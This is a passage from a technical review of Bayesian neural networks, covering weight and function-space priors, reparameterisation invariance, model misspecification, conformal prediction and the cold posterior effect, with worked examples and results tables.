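Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Near $w = 1$ the squared error relative to $f_1$ is quadratic, so the coefficient is 1/2. Near $w = 0$ the squared error relative to $f_2$ is proportional to $w^{16}$, so the coefficient is 1/16, and the random table counts as simpler. If the two functions have a mean squared difference of 1, the settings of $w$ with squared error below $10^{-8}$ fill 32% of the interval for the table and about 0.001% for the identity. Lau and colleagues regard the example as contrived, because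 the weights of a real network act more like a program's source code than like a parameter that moves a model between two ready-made functions. They suspect, but have not proved, that the LLC may measure complexity in a less model-dependent way for neural networks.

The guarantee about new data also covers only data from the same source as the training set. Two mechanisms can agree on all such data and differ elsewhere. Levine points out that the theory does not imply that the mechanism with the lower coefficient is the one the developers intended.

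## The view that weights are the wrong place to put the probabilities

All the views so far start from a probability distribution over weights, but people who use a network care about its outputs. Sceptics object that nobody has beliefs about weights and that very different weights can compute the same function. Some would put the probabilities on functions instead. Others doubt that Bayes' rule helps much when the model is wrong and the posterior is only crudely approximated.

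### Beliefs that nobody holds

No one can say whether a particular weight in an image classifier is more likely to be 0.1 or −0.3. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that researchers choose the usual vague priors for convenience, not because they capture beliefs about the data. Any arbitrary features of the prior carry over to the posterior wherever the data do not override them.

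Gelada and Buckman turned this into an argument about uncertainty in an early version of a blog post, later revised. Suppose two networks label every training photograph correctly, but only one does well on new photographs. Both have a likelihood of 1, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. If their prior probabilities are equal, so are their posterior probabilities. More training photographs may rule out this bad network, but large networks can fit even wrong labels, so another one will fit all the data and do badly on new photographs. Useful uncertainty therefore requires a prior that gives more probability to functions that generalise.

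Gelada and Buckman suspected that Gaussian priors do not favour functions that generalise over others that fit the training data equally well. They reasoned that training moves the weights only slightly from their random start, and a Gaussian gives nearby settings similar densities. They called this speculation, and the argument is incomplete because it compares densities at single points, whereas the probability of a function depends on all the weight settings that compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that those probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude and are higher for simple functions. So the usual prior does favour some functions over others, but that does not make it a good prior.

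One response is to design better priors over weights. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examined networks trained with SGD. The weights of fully connected networks had more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and the weights of convolutional networks were spatially correlated. Priors with these features improved performance on several image data sets. However, these priors describe the weights that training produces, so they are not quite beliefs held before seeing data.

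Even when people have relevant knowledge, a prior over weights can be a bad way to express it. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) encoded prior knowledge as a network with chosen weights, for ranking tasks with only 10 or 20 labelled examples. Training a dropout network to learn only the deviation from that network's output raised its ranking score from 0.54 to 0.65. Using the same weights as the centre of a Gaussian prior for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.21. The chosen network used only a few hidden units, so the prior held the rest of the weights near zero. The two results come from different inference methods, but the drop under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is large.

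### Priors over functions

In November 2024, researchers at a seminar on Bayesian methods in modern AI, held at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, debated whether anyone can build a prior for neural networks that they actually believe in. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, reports that some participants suggested priors over functions may be easier to specify than priors over weights.

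The usual method starts with a Gaussian process that expresses what the user expects, such as smoothness. The user picks a finite set of inputs $Z$, called measurement points, and the Gaussian process gives a joint Gaussian $p(f_Z)$ for the outputs there. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound with a different penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D \mid f)] - \text{KL}(q(f_Z) \,\|\, p(f_Z))$$

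$q$ may still be a distribution over the network's weights, but the penalty compares outputs. Suppose the Gaussian process gives the outputs at two nearby inputs a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The outputs (1, 1) then have about 13,000 times the prior density of (1, −1). A penalty on the squared weights cannot directly express this preference.

The method works only as well as the choice of measurement points, because the penalty has little influence away from the region they cover. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recommends points that represent the region a typical ship visits. The divergence is also infinite if there are more measurement points than weights, because the network's possible outputs then occupy zero volume in the space over which the Gaussian process spreads its probability. Practical methods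 therefore use a regularised divergence.

Other methods match the network to the prior before training. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts both the weight prior and the activation functions of a wide, shallow network until networks sampled from that prior behave like a chosen Gaussian process. *laplax* (2025) describes a software library that offers a Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior. It recommends this method for scientific problems, where people often know a lot about the function in advance. For photographs, it is much harder to say which functions of the pixels are plausible.

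### Several weight settings, one function

In the earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$, the settings (1, 4) and (2, 2) give the same function, $4x$. A Gaussian centred on (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each weight gives (1, 4) a density 22,000 times lower than (2, 2). Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, call this a fundamental flaw, because the true posterior should give each function a single density.

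That claim is too strong for the posteriors people use. The two settings have the same likelihood, but under a standard Gaussian prior the exact posterior is 90 times denser at (2, 2), because its squared weights sum to 8 instead of 17. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaussian priors generally favour such balanced weights. Unequal densities are consistent with the rules of probability, because the probability of a function is the total over all the settings that compute it.

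The real trouble with the Gaussian is its shape. At (2, 2), a small move in the direction (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged, so the data do not narrow the Gaussian in that direction. With a prior variance of 1, the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1 there. But the settings with product 4 form a curve, and the Gaussian extends along a straight line. A draw at distance $t$ along the line has the slope

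$$\left(2 + \tfrac{t}{\sqrt 2}\right)\left(2 - \tfrac{t}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 4 - \tfrac{t^2}{2}$$

At two standard deviations the slope is 2 instead of 4, however much data there is. A large network has many such directions, and the errors add up. Linearising the network removes these errors, because the linear model's output does not change in the direction (1, −1). This explains why linearisation improves the Laplace method even though it is a further approximation.

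Roy and colleagues also built a posterior that follows the curves. It takes many small random steps, recomputes the Gauss–Newton matrix after each one, and moves only in directions that change the predictions on the training data. They compared its accuracy with that of the two Laplace methods, using networks of 44,000 weights for the first two data sets and 270,000 for the third:

| Data set | Laplace draws in the real network | Linearised Laplace | Steps that follow the curves |
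|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Guessing would score about 10%. All three methods used the same prior strength, which may have suited some better than others, but the plain draws did so badly that this doesn't matter much.

Swapping hidden units creates separate copies of the same network in weight space. In the network $a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$, the settings (1, 3, 2, 0.5) and (2, 0.5, 1, 3) for $(a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2)$ compute the same function, but the setting halfway between them computes a different one. An approximation that matches the posterior exactly around one copy and omits the others predicts as well as the full posterior, but for a layer of 100 units its KL divergence from the full posterior is $\ln(100!)$, or about 364. An approximation's distance from the weight posterior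 is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts.

Kobialka and colleagues argue that redundancy also makes the posterior easier to sample. If $M$ hidden units together produce the slope of 4, the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is $4/M$, which is 4 with one unit and 0.04 with 100. As $M$ grows, each weight's distribution approaches the prior and the gaps between the posterior's peaks fill in. In their experiments on a regression problem and on Fashion-MNIST, predictions stopped improving after 10 to 20 chains. They conclude that sampling the posterior is feasible and that weight priors are not meaningless. However, if each weight's distribution stays close to the prior, what the network has learned is in the correlations between weights, which supports the sceptics' point that single weights are the wrong thing to reason about.

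In an August 2026 lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Søren Hauberg, who worked with Roy on the curve-following method, described a method that needs less computation. It draws a random change to the weights and projects out the part that would alter the predictions on the training data. It does this one batch at a time, so it never has to build the full matrix, and it has run on a network of 28 million weights. Hauberg concluded that "Bayesian methods give you what you want, but they don't work." He thinks the curve-following method takes too much computation to be worthwhile, and he does not currently recommend his group's own methods.

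### When the model is wrong

The theorem behind averaging assumes that the likelihood is correct. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the likelihood almost never exactly represents how the data arose.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual priors can greatly overestimate the randomness in the high-quality labels of MNIST and CIFAR, two standard image benchmarks. Curation can reduce this randomness. Suppose the curators keep a photograph only if three people independently give it the same label. If one network gives that label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single label favours the first network by 1.5 to 1, and three agreeing labels favour it by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. The usual likelihood counts only one label, so it understates the evidence.

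Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each photograph, exaggerates the evidence if every copy counts as a new example. The common alternative is to average the log-likelihood over the copies, but exponentiating that average does not give a probability distribution over labels. If a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on its mirror image, the result is 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", which add up to 0.89 instead of 1.

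Generalised Bayesian updating drops the requirement that the likelihood be right. It replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss $\mathcal{L}(w, D)$ that measures how badly the weights fit the data:

$$p_\omega(w \mid D) \propto e^{-\omega \mathcal{L}(w, D)}\, p(w)$$

Given a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and a weight $\omega$, the generalised posterior $q(w) \propto p(w)\exp(-\omega\mathcal{L}(w))$ minimises $\omega\,\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))$ over all distributions $q$. By this measure, it is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, whether or not the model is true. Bayes' rule is the special case in which $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\omega = 1$. The drawback of the general form is that the user must choose $\omega$. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) chooses it with a score that rewards unbiased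 estimates and calibrated intervals.

At Dagstuhl, Daniel Roy of the University of Toronto offered another defence, based on regret, the extra loss compared with the best available alternative. Give $K$ networks equal prior probability. The evidence is the average of their likelihoods, so it is at least $1/K$ of the highest one. The total log loss of the Bayesian average, as it predicts the examples one by one, therefore exceeds that of the best network by at most $\ln K$, even if all the networks are wrong. For networks A, B and C, the average's loss is 4.32 and A's is 3.91, a gap of 0.41 against a limit of 1.10. For a large network the limit may be too large to be useful, because the settings that predict as well as the best one can have a very small prior probability.

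### Tools that need no posterior

Fortuin and colleagues write that unrealistic expectations of Bayesian methods lead researchers to overlook simpler alternatives, such as rescaling uncertainties after training, conformal prediction and the bootstrap.

Temperature scaling rescales the outputs of a finished network. If $z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, the new probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

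with a single number $t$ chosen to maximise the log-likelihood on held-out data. With $t = 2$, a probability of 0.95 for "cat" becomes 0.81. Despite the name, $t$ is not the posterior temperature $T$, which changes the probabilities of weight settings before any averaging. Temperature scaling leaves the weights alone and never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same. It also gives two photographs with identical scores the same confidence, even if one of them is unlike anything in the training data.

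Conformal prediction returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. For a 90% guarantee, the procedure is:

1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

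The guarantee holds because the new photograph's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph given a 0.95 probability of being a cat gets the set "cat", and one given 0.60 gets "cat or dog".

The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though the sets will be larger. But the 90% is an average over inputs. If nine in ten photographs are sharp and the rest are blurred, the sets can meet the guarantee with 95% coverage on the sharp ones and only 45% on the blurred ones. The guarantee also assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the old and new photographs carries no information. Photographs from a different camera may violate this. A set also lacks the probabilities that a user needs to weigh unequal losses, as in the earlier decision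 to pass a photograph to a person. Gillis and Trappenberg treat conformal prediction and rescaling as complements to Bayesian methods, and the scores in step 2 can come from a Bayesian model average.

The bootstrap trains several networks, each on a data set of the original size sampled with replacement from the training data, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Each sample omits about 37% of the original examples. The method needs no prior, but it takes as much training as a deep ensemble of the same size.

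### Making only some weights random

Sharma and colleagues accept averaging over hypotheses but argue that not every weight has to be random. They prove that a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous predictive distribution over $n$ output numbers with only $n$ random biases (constants added to hidden units). For one output, a random number passed through a suitable function can produce any continuous distribution, and the rest of the network only has to learn that function. The random biases must come before the last layer, because a regression network in which only the last layer's weights are random and Gaussian can produce only Gaussian outputs. Like Farquhar's result on deep mean-field networks, the theorem shows what a network can express but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

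They also tested four inference methods on eight data sets and found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. With mean-field variational inference on a large residual network, the results were:

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
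| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Last block and last layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

Sharma and colleagues reused settings that other researchers had tuned for the fully random and ordinary networks, which put the partly random ones at a disadvantage. With the Laplace approximation, randomising only the first and last layers slightly beat randomising everything, with 900 times fewer random weights. But the best choice of weights to randomise differed between methods, so users would have to find it by trial.

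These comparisons may only show how bad the approximations are, so Sharma and colleagues re-examined the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of Izmailov and colleagues. The three chains agreed on the class of 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but on less than 60% of images with certain corruptions. Resampling a single chain gave agreement above 94%, so the chains disagreed because they had explored different functions, not because there were too few samples. If even that much computation doesn't reach the posterior, following Bayes' rule is a weak reason to make every weight random.

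### The diagnosis at Dagstuhl

Fortuin and colleagues, who organised the seminar, concluded that Bayesian deep learning often fails to deliver its promised benefits. They attributed this to the difficulty of computing posteriors, a lack of flexible priors and a shortage of suitable benchmarks. Participants conceded that other methods can sometimes supply uncertainty estimates, but thought Bayesian methods had a unique advantage because they can update a model on new data without retraining it from scratch.

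Researchers disagreed about Bayesian methods for large models. Some argued that Bayes' rule concerns beliefs about things in the world, not abstract parameters, and that point estimates or conformal prediction are often more worthwhile. Others attributed the problems to the implementations rather than the theorem, and said that Bayesian methods still help in adapting a large model to a small data set. Laurence Aitchison argued that ordinary pre-training is already equivalent to Bayesian model averaging as long as the model sees each example only once.

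Experiments cannot show whether a distribution over weights expresses anyone's beliefs. Nor are they needed to show that several weight settings can represent the same function, or that the optimality theorem requires a correct model, since both are mathematical facts. Experiments can test how much these facts matter in practice, whether the usual prior favours good functions, and whether simpler tools do as well. Participants thought the standard image benchmarks were poorly suited to answering these questions, and proposed tests based on sequential learning and the outcomes of decisions.

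## Whether accurate posteriors predict better than a single trained network

If the argument for averaging over the posterior is right, an accurate average should have higher accuracy and log-likelihood than a single trained network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported the opposite for two common networks. A year later, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posteriors of nearly the same networks far more thoroughly, and their averages beat ordinary training. Differences in how the two groups prepared the training images explain most of the disagreement on photographs, but they don't explain every case.

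### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. They sampled with a version of SGHMC that rescaled the steps layer by layer and let the step size fall to zero over each cycle of 50 passes through the data. They ran it for 1,500 passes with a standard Gaussian prior and kept the network at the end of each cycle, which gave 27 networks to average. Their second network, a CNN-LSTM, combined convolutional and recurrent layers and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its chain ran for 500 passes and produced seven networks.

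On CIFAR-10, the average at T = 1 had an accuracy of 88.2%, while a single network trained with SGD for 200 passes reached 92.2%. On IMDB, the average reached 82.0%, which was also worse than SGD. The IMDB comparison somewhat favoured SGD, because the SGD network soon overfitted and Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result from any point in training.

On CIFAR-10, sampling at lower temperatures markedly improved both accuracy and log-likelihood once T was below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions of the sampled networks beat the SGD network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at low temperatures is called the cold posterior effect.

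Cooling has the same effect as repeating the data set 1/T times and multiplying the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. Suppose networks A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at T = 1, and the weighted average of their predictions for "cat" is 0.60. At T = 0.5 the posterior probabilities are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the average is 0.72. At T = 0.1, A has 99.8% of the probability and the average is 0.95. A real posterior has many peaks, so as T approaches zero the average becomes something like a deep ensemble. Part of a cold posterior's advantage over one SGD network may therefore come from ensembling.

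If the prior and likelihood are right, no other temperature can be expected to predict better than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data generated from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, where both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and their own sampler predicted best at T = 1. So where another temperature predicted better on real data, the prior, the likelihood or the sampling had to be at fault.

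Wenzel and colleagues also found that researchers had been cooling posteriors for years. Four earlier papers on sampling had used temperatures below 1, two of them by accident. Several papers on variational inference had shrunk the penalty for moving away from the prior to a fifth or a tenth of its proper size, and sometimes to much less, which amounts to cooling the likelihood. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

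### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same problems

Izmailov and colleagues produced such networks with their HMC runs. They replaced the batch normalisation in Wenzel and colleagues' design, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately. They also left out the data augmentation, which randomly flipped and shifted each image. All the methods they compared used the same 40,960 images and T = 1.

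They used two measures of how close each method's predictions came to HMC's. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If one gives an image probabilities of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and the other gives 0.60 and 0.40, the total variation for that image is 0.35.

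| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGD, single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGHMC with cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

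The agreement and total variation in the HMC row compare one chain with the other two, so they show how closely we could expect a perfect method to match HMC's predictions.

HMC also had the highest accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. SGD was the worst calibrated on all three data sets, and the other methods were about equal. On five small regression problems, HMC usually did clearly better than the alternatives. The main exception was a set of Boston house prices, where two other methods had slightly smaller errors but much worse log-likelihoods.

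These gains come from averaging, because a single HMC sample predicts worse than an SGD network. For some test images, some samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0, but the average was well calibrated.

The comparison gives less support to the idea that the posterior must be accurate to improve on a single network. HMC beat the deep ensemble by 1.1 percentage points but used roughly 2,400 times the computation. SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC after about 10,000 passes, even though its predicted probabilities differed noticeably from HMC's. The ensemble and SGLD both got most of the improvement over a single network without reproducing the reference posterior.

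HMC did badly on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the test images at five strengths. HMC was no better than a single SGD network and six points worse than the deep ensemble, probably because averaging no longer made up for the weakness of the individual samples. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with added noise, cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 removed HMC's disadvantage. So a cold posterior can help on corrupted data even when T = 1 is best on data like the training set.

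"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" also tested whether low confidence could identify unfamiliar images, meaning images from a different dataset. The score is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. Two methods designed for this task, ODIN and a Mahalanobis-distance method, scored 0.858 and 0.882. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, which look less like CIFAR-10, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, but ODIN scored 0.967 and the Mahalanobis method 0.991. Averaging over the posterior was therefore slightly better than using an ensemble, but much worse than the specialised methods when the unfamiliar images were easier to tell apart from CIFAR-10.

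### Data augmentation

To find out why their results differed from Wenzel and colleagues', Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier group's code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, and with each kind of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
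| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without it. The normalisation did not change the direction of the effect. This is strong evidence about the original CIFAR-10 result, because the sampler was the same in all four rows.

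Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without data augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8% at a temperature of T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the cross-entropies were almost identical. They called this result slightly inconclusive and pointed out that the IMDB network, which never used augmentation, also did better at temperatures below 1.

The IMDB result has not replicated well either. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% in the original paper. They also ran HMC on that network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 had the highest accuracy and log-likelihood, and beat both SGD and a deep ensemble, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. The original paper used a prior variance of 1 and the HMC runs used at most 1/40, so comparing their results doesn't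 separate the effect of the sampler from the effect of the prior.

Augmentation can cause the effect because the usual code averages the log-likelihood over the copies of an image. With $K$ copies $x_1, \dots, x_K$, the image's contribution to the posterior is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k, w)^{1/K}$$

so each copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. If $K = 10$ and a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on one copy, that copy multiplies the network's posterior density by $0.5^{0.1} = 0.93$ instead of 0.5. The posterior therefore includes many networks that fit the copies poorly. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, credit this explanation to earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Cooling to T = 0.1 would give every copy full weight. That is probably too much, since ten copies of one photograph contain less information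 than ten photographs.

The HMC result is also a limited guide to practice because HMC was run without data augmentation. Its 89.6% accuracy is below the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from one SGD network with augmentation. Their network also had 50,000 training images instead of 40,960 and used batch normalisation, but augmentation is probably the main reason for its lead. On this benchmark, augmentation improved accuracy more than averaging over the posterior did. Izmailov and colleagues left combining augmentation with HMC to future work.

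Nabarro and colleagues developed a correct treatment of data augmentation in 2022 and still found the cold posterior effect, according to both Marek and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, conclude that augmentation is sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary.

### Curated labels

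Laurence Aitchison attributes the effect to how people build benchmarks. In his model, an image enters the data set only if $S$ independent labellers agree, so the likelihood should be the usual one raised to the power $S$, which amounts to cooling it to $T = 1/S$. With ten labellers, the best temperature would be about 0.1.

Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on a real curated data set, but they could produce one in tests that curated data artificially at different strengths. They argue that real curation should have a weaker effect than the model implies, because the model requires unanimous agreement, the strictest rule possible, while real curation tolerates some disagreement.

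Aitchison's theory also implies that the best temperature should not depend on the size of the training set, because a random subset of a curated data set is as curated as the whole. Noci and colleagues tested this by training on subsets and found that the cold posterior effect became stronger as the subset got smaller. Curation can therefore contribute to the effect, but it is unlikely to be the main cause on standard benchmarks. The HMC results on CIFAR-10 are further evidence for this, since its labels were carefully checked and the average at T = 1 still did well.

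### How much noise the likelihood assumes

In regression, the user can specify how noisy the data are by choosing the noise variance. Classification has no such setting, so a user who knows that every training label is correct can express this only indirectly, through the prior over weights.

Adjusting the width of a Gaussian prior does not help much. Marek and colleagues sampled ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with priors of many widths. Wider priors produced more confident networks before training, but at T = 1 the posterior networks had low confidence on the training images for every prior width. Cooled posteriors could reach a confidence of 99%.

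Wenzel and colleagues object that a cooled likelihood is not a probability distribution. If a network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, then at T = 0.5 the cooled values are 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52. Marek and colleagues respond by moving the cooling into the prior. Their confidence prior multiplies the density of a weight setting, for each training image, by

$$\left(\max_k \hat y_k\right)^{1/T - 1}$$

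where $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. If the network's favourite class is the correct one, multiplying this by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cooled likelihood. At T = 0.1, a network that gives the correct label 0.9 gets $0.9^9 \times 0.9 = 0.35$, which is $0.9^{10}$.

The two versions differ when the network is confidently wrong. If it assigns probability 0.1 to the correct label and 0.9 to another, the confidence prior yields $0.9^9 \times 0.1 = 0.039$, whereas the cooled likelihood yields $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. The confidence prior therefore creates peaks in the posterior where the network is sure of the wrong answer, and samplers get stuck in them. Marek and colleagues accept that nobody can sample this posterior in practice. Its value is theoretical, because it shows that a cold posterior approximates an ordinary T = 1 posterior with a different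 prior.

They also built a version they could sample, called DirClip, which rewards networks for giving some classes very small probabilities. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and strengthened this reward step by step. Test accuracy rose from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior without cooling. At the stronger settings, sampling from random weights collapsed to 10% accuracy, so the sampler had to start from a network that already fitted every training label. This makes it hard to tell how well the samples represent the posterior.

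Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, draws a more general conclusion, that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the cold posterior effect only if the T = 1 posterior underfits. Cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. If only the likelihood is cooled, and $\beta = 1/T$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_\beta[\ln p(D \mid w)] = \text{Var}_\beta[\ln p(D \mid w)]$$

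and a variance can't be negative. For networks A, B and C, the mean log-likelihood of the training data is −4.26 at T = 1, −4.14 at T = 0.5 and −3.91 at T = 0.1. Cooling helps on new data when T = 1 leaves too much probability on networks that fit badly. Augmentation, curation and an unsuitable prior can all have that result, which may be why each of them can produce the effect.

A wrong model can hurt prediction in ways other than underfitting. Wenzel and colleagues mention an analysis by Masegosa, which starts from the fact that averaging networks' predictions never gives a higher loss than the networks' average loss. The Bayes posterior minimises a bound on that average loss, so it doesn't take into account the benefit of disagreement between networks. When the model is wrong, a distribution that favours useful disagreement can predict better. This doesn't explain why cooling helps, since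 cooling reduces disagreement.

### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the prior of causing the cold posterior effect. Single networks drawn from their standard Gaussian prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. However, the effect remained at every prior variance they tried. They also found that deeper and wider networks needed colder posteriors, which fits their suspicion because a larger network has more weights for the prior to influence.

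Noci and colleagues found that the cold posterior effect was stronger on smaller subsets of the training data. We would expect this if the prior causes the effect. The log-likelihood sums over the training examples while the log prior counts only once, so the prior matters most when data are scarce.

Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. According to Noci and colleagues, the priors in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* that allow more extreme weights improved predictions in fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, these priors removed the effect but improved performance less. Priors with spatial correlations between weights improved convolutional networks without reducing the effect. A prior can therefore improve predictions while leaving the best temperature below 1, so the best temperature is not a reliable measure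 of how good a prior is.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior had little effect on performance when they used HMC. On IMDB, the accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows more extreme weights. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, every width of Gaussian prior they tried gave better results than SGD, although very narrow priors lowered performance. These runs used single chains of 40 or 80 samples, so they are better for comparing priors than for measuring the best possible performance. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights, at least at these data set sizes.

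### The approximation

Poor sampling was the first suspected cause, and Wenzel and colleagues devised tests for it. Their sampler keeps a momentum for each weight, and at T = 1 the momenta should follow a known Gaussian distribution. They checked this separately for each group of weights, such as those in one layer. If the simulation is accurate, 99% of the readings should lie within a certain range. With both refinements on, 98.9% did for ResNet-20 and 95.4% for the IMDB network, compared with 68% and 38% with both off. The test can detect local errors in the simulation but can't show whether the chain has missed a distant part of the posterior.

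The cold posterior effect can occur without any approximation. Adlam and colleagues found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model assumed more noise than the data contained. With one training target of 1, a prior variance of 1 and an assumed noise variance of 1, the predicted mean at that input is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the true noise variance is 0.1, the correct mean is 1/1.1 = 0.91, and cooling the likelihood to T = 0.1 gives the same value.

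A bad approximation can produce the cold posterior effect, however. Duffield and colleagues trained the CNN-LSTM on IMDB with a prior variance of 1/40, using several inference methods. The Gaussian approximations performed much better below T = 1, while the samplers showed only a very mild effect. Cooling the parallel chains further, towards an ordinary deep ensemble, made performance worse. They conclude that the effect has more to do with crude approximations than with Bayesian learning.

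Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. For each of seven inference methods, they tried up to four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They ran each configuration three times.

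The choice among the four prior families hardly mattered, even though they differ greatly in how often they produce extreme weights. The inference method mattered a lot. Cooling considerably helped the two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON. One reason is that mean-field fits overstate the variance of predictions near the training data, which cooling partly corrects. Cooling had varying effects on the linearised Laplace approximation. It made less difference to the particle methods, which train a group of networks that repel each other, and the least difference when the repulsion acted on the weights instead of the outputs.

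The weak effect of cooling in particle methods is limited evidence that the exact posterior predicts well at T = 1. Cooling sharpens the posterior's peaks without moving them. A small group of networks in a space with millions of dimensions probably stays near the peaks at any temperature, so its predictions would change little even if the exact posterior predicted badly at T = 1. Cheng and colleagues did not compare their methods with a reference posterior. They also kept the prior's width fixed, so their experiment tests the shapes of simple priors and doesn't rule out better priors.

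Their practical advice is to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then try other simple priors. That is sensible for anyone who uses mean-field methods, but a user who tunes the temperature can no longer argue that Bayes' rule alone determines the right average.

### Larger networks

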